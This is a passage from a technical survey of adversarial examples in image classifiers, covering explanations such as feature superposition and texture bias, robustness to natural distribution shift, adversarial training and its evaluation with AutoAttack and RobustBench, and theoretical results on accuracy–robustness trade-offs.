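where the sum covers all the other features and is called interference. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the feature for "deer" by 0.05. An ordinary picture that fully activates two of them adds 0.1 to the reading for "deer". An attacker who raises all 100 by just 0.1 adds 0.5. As in the linear account, many small changes add up, but here they are changes to features rather than pixels.

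In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them, and they varied the amount of superposition by changing how many features were active at once. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

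Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition in ResNet-18, an ImageNet network, because nobody knows how to control superposition directly in a large image classifier. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a few features at a time. It was more accurate on the more robust versions of ResNet-18, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition, though this evidence is indirect. A many-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

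Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In small linear networks, they calculated the most effective perturbation from the overlaps between classes. A standard attack found perturbations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all its classes at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks when the networks arranged their features in the same way. Only 5% transferred when the features in the data were unrelated and their arrangement varied by chance, compared with 98% when strong correlations between features led every network to nearly the same arrangement.

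They then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The strongest result therefore came from a much less accurate network, which classified 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the wider one. Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern when a common training penalty on large weights led them to use fewer dimensions.

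Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. Earlier results support the second point, because linear classifiers can be highly vulnerable even though they have no hidden layer into which to compress features.

The relabelling experiments show that networks learn real but fragile features and that ordinary attacks exploit them. The experiments with noisy or shuffled labels show that networks can also be vulnerable without such features. Superposition has been shown to cause vulnerability in small networks built to study it, but in full-sized classifiers it is still one of several possible explanations. The linear and tilted-boundary accounts mostly describe where a network's decision boundaries lie, while the features account describes what the network learns from the data, so all three can be partly true of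 the same network.

### Texture and shape

The relabelling experiments don't reveal what the fragile features look like. Other researchers have asked which visible cues networks use. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, to make, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They showed such pictures to people for 300 milliseconds each and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Both had to choose from 16 categories. The researchers calculated

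shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias figures leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used design, had 22.1%.

The training data was at least part of the cause. When the researchers replaced the textures of all the ImageNet photographs with the styles of random paintings and trained ResNet-50 on the result, its shape bias rose to 81%. They also tested networks that could only use separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among these networks' top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the painted versions. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using information about how the parts of an object fit together.

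The network trained on painted pictures was more robust to most kinds of image distortion, though not to blur. This doesn't prove that using shape made it more robust. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which training on painted pictures improved robustness independently of shape bias, and neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network performed on new data.

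Burgert and colleagues also object to the test itself. The borrowed textures often include pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of this problem. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage over shape. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. The cue that determines a network's answer when shape and texture conflict may also not be the one it needs most in ordinary pictures.

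They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into squares and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail while keeping most edges. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

| Viewer | Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
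| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training reduces this dependence. They also found that networks for satellite pictures relied more on texture, while networks for medical pictures often relied on colour.

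However, fine shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing does. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the comparison fair by measuring how well a simple analysis, without a neural network, could still separate the categories after each change. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when blur removed texture than when warping disrupted shape. This supports the original claim about texture. But they also used warping instead of shuffling, so matching the damage may not fully explain the reversal. Their measure may also miss information that networks use.

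Across the experiments, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks tend to classify images by texture when it conflicts with shape, though different training can change this. Researchers still dispute which cue these networks rely on more in ordinary pictures, because the answer depends on how each cue is removed.

### Human responses to adversarial images

If adversarial perturbations contain real features of the target class, people might also respond to them a little. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made perturbations that fooled many networks at once and showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. People choosing between two classes made more mistakes than when the same perturbations were upside down, so the disruption came from the pattern and not merely from the amount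 of change.

Short viewing times make any task harder, so this result is weak evidence about normal vision. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave people unlimited time. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and had to choose which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. They chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

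These results suggest that adversarial perturbations are not always meaningless to people. But the participants showed only a slight preference in a forced choice and could still see what the photograph showed, while a network given a similar perturbation may label the photograph as something else with near certainty.

### Failures without an attacker

A classifier that relies on features specific to its training pictures may also fail when nobody is attacking it. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the old one. The models that did best on the old set generally did best on the new one too, which suggests that years of competition on the same pictures had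 not produced models that were good only at those pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder and the models generalized poorly to them.

Much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 came from how its pictures were selected. Its creators tried to match the difficulty of the original ImageNet test set by using how often paid workers agreed that a picture showed the labelled object. With only a few workers per picture, some unclear pictures get a high score by luck. If the new pool of candidates contains more unclear pictures, more of them are selected, and the new test set is harder than its scores suggest. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore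 weak evidence that classifiers fail on new pictures of equal difficulty.

Other test sets change the pictures on purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. From AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNets, errors on damaged pictures fell hardly any faster than errors on clean ones, so damage still added about as much to the newer networks' error rates.

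For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects in unusual orientations, such as a chair lying on its side, from unusual viewpoints and in unexpected places. Classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet, counting only the types of object that appear in both. These are real photographs of familiar things, so the result suggests that the classifiers had relied heavily on how people usually photograph them.

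Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial perturbations, often carried over little or not at all to natural changes like these. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Because more accurate models usually do better on new data as well, they measured how far a model exceeded the accuracy its ImageNet score predicted. For example, if models that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on a new test set, a model that scores 75% and 66% is 3 points more robust than expected. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, but it left most of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the new data.

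Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked at the effect of scale in 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They used six groups of changes, including random perturbations, geometric masks laid over the picture, the ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic renderings. The average attack success rate roughly followed

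attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training pictures)

The formula gives about 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest, a modest improvement for about 18,000 times as much data. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger fall of 13.4 percentage points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the formula doesn't isolate the effect of data. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many pictures did no better. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this partly to DINOv2's more carefully selected data.

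None of the attacks used a model's gradients, so these improvements may not apply to the small, calculated perturbations of the earlier experiments. Six people who classified pictures under one of the masks stayed above 93% accuracy even with the mask at its most opaque, while most of the models tested got much worse. Retraining ResNet-50 on masked pictures helped it with masks of other shapes, but not with masks in new colours.

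## Tests of defences against perturbed images

Adversarial training extends retraining on altered pictures to calculated perturbations. Researchers generate adversarial examples against a network during training and teach it to label them correctly. This method has held up better than any other defence without a mathematical guarantee. Establishing this took several years, because many rival defences looked just as good until someone attacked them properly.

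### Training on the worst case

The fast gradient sign method needs so little computing that Goodfellow and colleagues could run it throughout training. They minimised the average of the network's loss on ordinary MNIST digits and its loss on the same digits perturbed to fool it at its current stage of training. The error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network misread 0.78% of ordinary digits, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size trained without attacks.

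The 17.9% error rate overstates the protection, because the researchers measured it with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues later trained networks on one-step attacks with large budgets and found that the networks learned to handle only the narrow range of perturbations this attack produces. Attacks with many steps still defeated them. Mądry and colleagues did not retest the 2014 network, so its error rate under a stronger attack could be anywhere above 17.9%. The network was also confident in its remaining mistakes, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

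Mądry and colleagues began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label and δ for a perturbation. *S* is the set of all perturbations within the budget, *L* is the loss, and E means the average over pictures. In the inner part, the attacker takes the weights as fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses the weights that make the average of these worst losses as low as possible. Suppose a picture has a loss of 0.1 unperturbed and 2.3 after the worst allowed change. Ordinary training can reduce the 0.1 only slightly, while adversarial training uses the 2.3 and so keeps adjusting the weights.

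If the worst loss for a picture is low enough, no allowed perturbation can change its label, whatever method the attacker uses. Nobody can calculate this worst loss exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, their many-step attack. At each training step, they attacked the current network, calculated the gradient at the attacked pictures and used it to update the weights. A classical theorem implies that this lowers the worst-case loss if the functions involved are smooth. Deep networks do not quite meet that condition, but the loss under attack fell steadily in the experiments.

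The CIFAR-10 network trained in this way had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a many-step attack and 45.8% under a longer version of the many-step attack, so the choice of attack alone changed the result by about ten points. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every picture the same label when trained against the many-step attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that a network needs a more complicated decision boundary to separate all the permitted variants of the pictures as well as the pictures themselves.

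### How a defence can hide the gradient

Most test attacks use the gradient of the loss to choose how to change an image, so a defence can pass the test by making the gradient useless, even if adversarial examples still exist. Suppose a program rounds every brightness value to one of ten levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. Slightly larger changes still push values to the next level, and enough of them together can change the label.

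Defensive distillation was the best-known early case. It trains a second network to imitate the confidence scores of a first, which makes the second network's raw scores very large. The softmax formula then turns these into probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the slopes of the usual loss almost vanish. The defence's inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner showed that their own attack, which uses the raw scores instead of the probabilities, fooled distilled networks every time.

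In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some of these included a step with no usable slope, like the rounding above. Others changed the picture or the network at random, so a slope calculated on one run was wrong on the next. Others ran a network repeatedly on its own output, and the long chain of calculations made the slopes shrink towards zero or grow too large to use.

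Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. If a step has no usable slope, an attacker can run the real defence to get the answer but calculate the slopes as if a smooth, similar step were in its place. If a defence is random, she can average its slopes over many runs, and she can restate the search to avoid a long chain. Within each defence's own perturbation budget, these methods reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two more. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The researchers found that its underlying principle offered no protection, but flaws in how it worked in practice hindered their attack.

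The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and neither hid its gradients. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the other kept 15% at about half the perturbation budget.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
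- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working well. An attacker with white-box access, for example, can do everything that one with black-box access can. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported an impossible 70% accuracy on pictures in which every pixel could change by 0.7 of the range from black to white. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.

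Researchers then began to treat Athalye and colleagues' list of five signs of hidden gradients as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that a defence can hide its gradients without showing any of these signs. They were mainly concerned with defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that their list might not cover every case.

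### Why adaptive attacks became the standard of proof

An attack may fail only because it was poor, and surviving a fixed set of attacks becomes weaker evidence of robustness once people design defences with that set in mind. The tester therefore has to study how the defence works and build an attack suited to it, known as an adaptive attack.

Adaptive tests, which use attacks designed for a particular defence, are not enough if only its inventors run them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although adaptive tests were customary by then and the inventors had attempted them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) points out that many such defences stopped standard attacks through the same few features. Inventors may also overlook the same weaknesses in testing as they did in design, so tests by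 outsiders are stronger evidence.

Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and skill, and because each one is different, their scores cannot be compared directly across many defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and colleagues created RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, without tuning them for each model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other using differences between the model's raw scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth searches at random without using gradients, so it may succeed against defences that hide them. Each attack tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail.

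RobustBench accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for a given image, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues introduced these rules because defences that break them usually make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the ranking, since they exclude some types of defence that could be good.

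The standard test gave almost every model a lower robust accuracy than its original paper had reported. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, four published defences score below 2%. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they reported.

AutoAttack's scores are only upper limits on robust accuracy. Against one model, its random search did much better than its gradient attacks, which is one sign of hidden gradients. When Croce and colleagues restarted the random search 30 times, the model's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. RobustBench therefore also publishes the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, and its organisers describe standard and adaptive tests as complementary.

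Faulty attack software can also make a defence seem more robust than it is. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, giving each the same maximum number of calculations. Implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and the researchers found five programming errors. Only a few implementations clearly outperformed the rest, and the researchers recommend testing new defences with these instead of the attacks usually used.

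### The most robust models so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary classifiers. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest AutoAttack score has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a budget of 8/255. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. On 1,000 unaltered pictures, the robust model would make about 64 mistakes and the ordinary one about 5.

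But the 75.28% has not survived an adaptive attack. The model uses MeanSparse, an addition to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. When testers used a smooth stand-in for this step to calculate the slopes, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%. The network without the addition scores 73.71%, and RobustBench ranks it first. The same thing has happened to other additions in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings:

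| Addition to a trained network | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Block that solves an equation for each picture, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

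All four additions seemed to help under the standard test, but the gain disappeared under a stronger one. The table is not good evidence that the additions did harm, because the attacks on the original networks may not have been as well tailored to them. In the last row, the stronger test included adversarial examples made for the original network, which also fooled the modified one.

That last defence also uses extra computation on each picture when the network is in use. This approach would let an owner add protection without retraining the network, but it has a poor record in these tests. Repeated calculation was one way the 2018 defences hid their gradients, and RobustBench's rule against optimisation loops keeps many such methods out of its rankings. MixedNUTS, which uses extra computation more modestly, has had some success. It combines the answers of an accurate network and a robust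 one. Its clean accuracy is 95.19% and its robust accuracy is 69.71%, compared with about 93.3% and 71% for the two single networks ranked just above it. It therefore improves the balance between the two scores, but not robustness itself.

Bunzel notes that the newest model in the rankings dates from 2024. The rankings omit a more recent model by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), who report a clean accuracy of 95.76% and a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used conventional adversarial training on a standard vision transformer, so no added component hides the gradient. Its robust accuracy is therefore less likely than MeanSparse's to fall sharply under an adaptive attack, but they report results only for AutoAttack.

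### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report the models' clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would have achieved. Bunzel compared each robust model both with the best ordinary model on the same dataset and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The table shows averages over all the models in each ranking.

| Test and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary model | Gap to a matched design |
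|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The matched figures are the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have newer designs. However, 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match are matched only to a related design, because nobody had published a score for an ordinary model of the exact design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the gap in the CIFAR-10 L2 ranking grows to 4.0. Many of the robust models also trained on extra pictures that their ordinary counterparts did not have, so the loss of accuracy on equal data may be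 larger than the table shows.

The averages include many older models. The ten most robust models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking average 93.7% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust are still 21.2 points below the best ordinary model. Someone deciding whether to use a robust model has to weigh this guaranteed loss of accuracy on ordinary images against the possibility of an attack.

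### Whether scale closes the gap

The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 66% for a model from October 2020, then more slowly to 73.7% in 2024. Bigger networks and more training pictures account for much of the later progress. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers now use image generators to make millions more. The smaller transformer tested by Wu and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.9% under a many-step attack when trained on the original pictures alone, and 73.8% when 90% of the training pictures came from a generator. The same change raised its clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%.

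Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while *E* is the loss that remains however large they become. The researchers let *B* and *E* depend on the quality of the generated pictures, since better pictures reduce the loss further.

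According to the formula, earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million weights beat the earlier record-holder, which had 267 million, by about a percentage point with the same amount of computing for training. Training a larger network for longer produced the 73.71% that now leads the ranking.

Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The largest training run in the study used somewhat more than 10^21 operations, so the forecast extends the trend almost a billionfold, and a small error in the fitted exponents would change the result greatly. The forecast also rests on one family of networks and one dataset. Wu and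 colleagues used a different family and reached 74.97% by making the network larger and training it five times as long. Better designs can evidently improve on the fitted trend, as Bartoldson and colleagues expected, but a score of 75% is little evidence for or against a ceiling at 90%.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. For each class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient to images that a network assigned to that class with at least 90% confidence. They then measured how many directions these images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10. The images that the network classifies as cats therefore fill nearly the whole space of possible pictures,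 so every picture has one of them nearby.

In a simplified model, a set of images that extends in more directions is closer, on average, to a random picture. If the set extends in *d* out of *D* directions, the average squared distance from the picture to the set is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a correction for the set's limited size. For CIFAR-10 pictures, this average falls from about 500 when *d* is small to about 50 when the set extends in every direction.

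The theory predicts that networks are more robust when the set of images they accept for each class has fewer dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks accepted a far wider range of images than people do, and they showed signs of matching human perception only for the few classes whose sets were closest in dimension to the set of photographs. But the link between dimension and robustness is a correlation, and adversarial training could reduce the number of dimensions as a side effect of making a network robust. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the set of images that people accept is larger than the set of photographs. A person would still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added.

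### When the attacked picture no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that flaws in the test caused part of the shortfall in accuracy. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that the best network had got wrong. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four viewers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network because the attack had changed what the picture appeared to show, for example by making a horse look like a different animal.

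If people would classify all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points is substantial, but smaller than one would infer from the usual score.

These figures are rough. Three researchers judging pictures from their own project are a very small sample, and they looked for invalid pictures only among the network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. Because the attacks were aimed at the network, the 90.5% estimates how many pictures still show what their label says, not how well people would withstand an attack designed for them. The result still counts against treating 100% as the target at 8/255, since some changes of that size affect what a person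 takes the picture to show.

### One budget as a stand-in for security

Testing at a fixed perturbation budget makes models comparable, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept most of its accuracy up to the budget used in training, then lost it abruptly at slightly larger budgets. Athalye and colleagues note that training on L∞ perturbations gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. For these reasons, Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare attacks over the whole range of budgets, much as Biggio and Roli had recommended for defences.

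Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small perturbations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. They defend the test partly on other grounds, such as evidence that networks trained to resist these perturbations are easier to interpret and adapt better to new tasks. Those benefits are a good reason to study the problem, but a score at 8/255 is still not a measure of security.

Robustness to perturbations within the budget does not guarantee robustness to everyday image damage. In an example that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of pictures correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does improve accuracy on average across all the types of damage in that test set.

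## Proofs about attacks and guarantees

The robust networks in the public rankings classify fewer ordinary pictures correctly than networks trained without attacks. Experiments cannot settle whether better training would close this gap or the task makes it unavoidable. Theorists have therefore studied simplified tasks for which they can prove an answer.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

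Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each example has one reliable feature and *d* weak ones:

- The reliable feature equals *y* with probability *p*, and −*y* otherwise.
- Each weak feature equals η·y plus random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose *p* is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average is then correct 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it more than on the reliable feature, which is correct 95% of the time.

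If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06 (2η), she can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses this average drops to 0.1% accuracy. The reliable feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η

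robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With *p* at 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. The 19% limit follows from counting examples. Out of 1,000, the reliable feature is wrong in about 50. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of those 50 cases. The attacker can shift the weak features of the other 950 examples until they look just like such cases from the opposite class. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, but they now indicate the wrong class, so it gets at most 190 right.

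The conflict comes from the data, so more training examples would not remove it. The best robust classifier uses only the reliable feature and is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. For one type of linear classifier, the researchers proved that adversarial training finds this solution, while ordinary training produces a classifier with over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and under 1% under attack.

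The relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that real photographs also contain weak, fragile features. The theorem also assumes that robust features alone cannot reach the same accuracy, which the experiments did not show. People seem to manage with robust features, though Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using features that people ignore.

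### Classes that are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argued that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between training images of different classes, after removing a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

| Dataset | Usual perturbation budget | Smallest distance between classes |
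|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet, selected classes | 0.005 | 0.180 |

They then proved that if all classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when every picture is changed by any amount smaller than *r*. This classifier gives each picture the label of the nearest class. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from any other, so after such a change it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be 0.106, over three times the largest change usually allowed in attacks.

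The theorem does not contradict the one by Tsipras and colleagues, because the bell curves in their task overlap and no gap separates the classes. The disagreement is about which assumption fits photographs, and the measured distances are weaker evidence than they appear. In the theorem, a class includes every picture that could ever belong to it, while the measurements cover only the pictures in a dataset, a limit that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A sample from the task with 10,000 weak features would easily pass the same test, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict in that task. With so many features, two examples from opposite classes usually differ by more than 5 in at least one of them, which is over 80 times the attacker's budget.

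The theorem also doesn't show how to find the classifier. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods fitted their training pictures much better than new ones. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training pictures and 83.5% of unaltered test pictures. Under attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 percentage points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed these gaps, and with one training method it raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%.

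### The extra examples that robustness needs

A gap between training and test results suggests a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. Their task has two classes whose examples scatter around opposite centres in *d* dimensions. Each coordinate of a centre is about 1 or −1, and the noise added to it is of the order of d^(1/4), or about 7 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

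A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. With a perturbation budget of ε, however, a robust classifier needs a number *n* of examples that satisfies

c₁ · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ · ε²√d

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, every possible learning method does about as badly under attack as guessing. For a fixed budget, the requirement therefore grows roughly with √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

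The difference comes from noise. One example gives the learner very little information about any single value of the centres. On a new, unaltered example, this information adds up over thousands of values while the errors mostly cancel. But an attacker can shift each value by enough to cancel the learner's information about it, leaving nothing useful. The learner therefore needs enough examples to gain more information about each value than the attacker can erase.

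The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples whose values are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to a network gave almost the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. This helps explain why defences that worked on MNIST were often much less effective on colour photographs.

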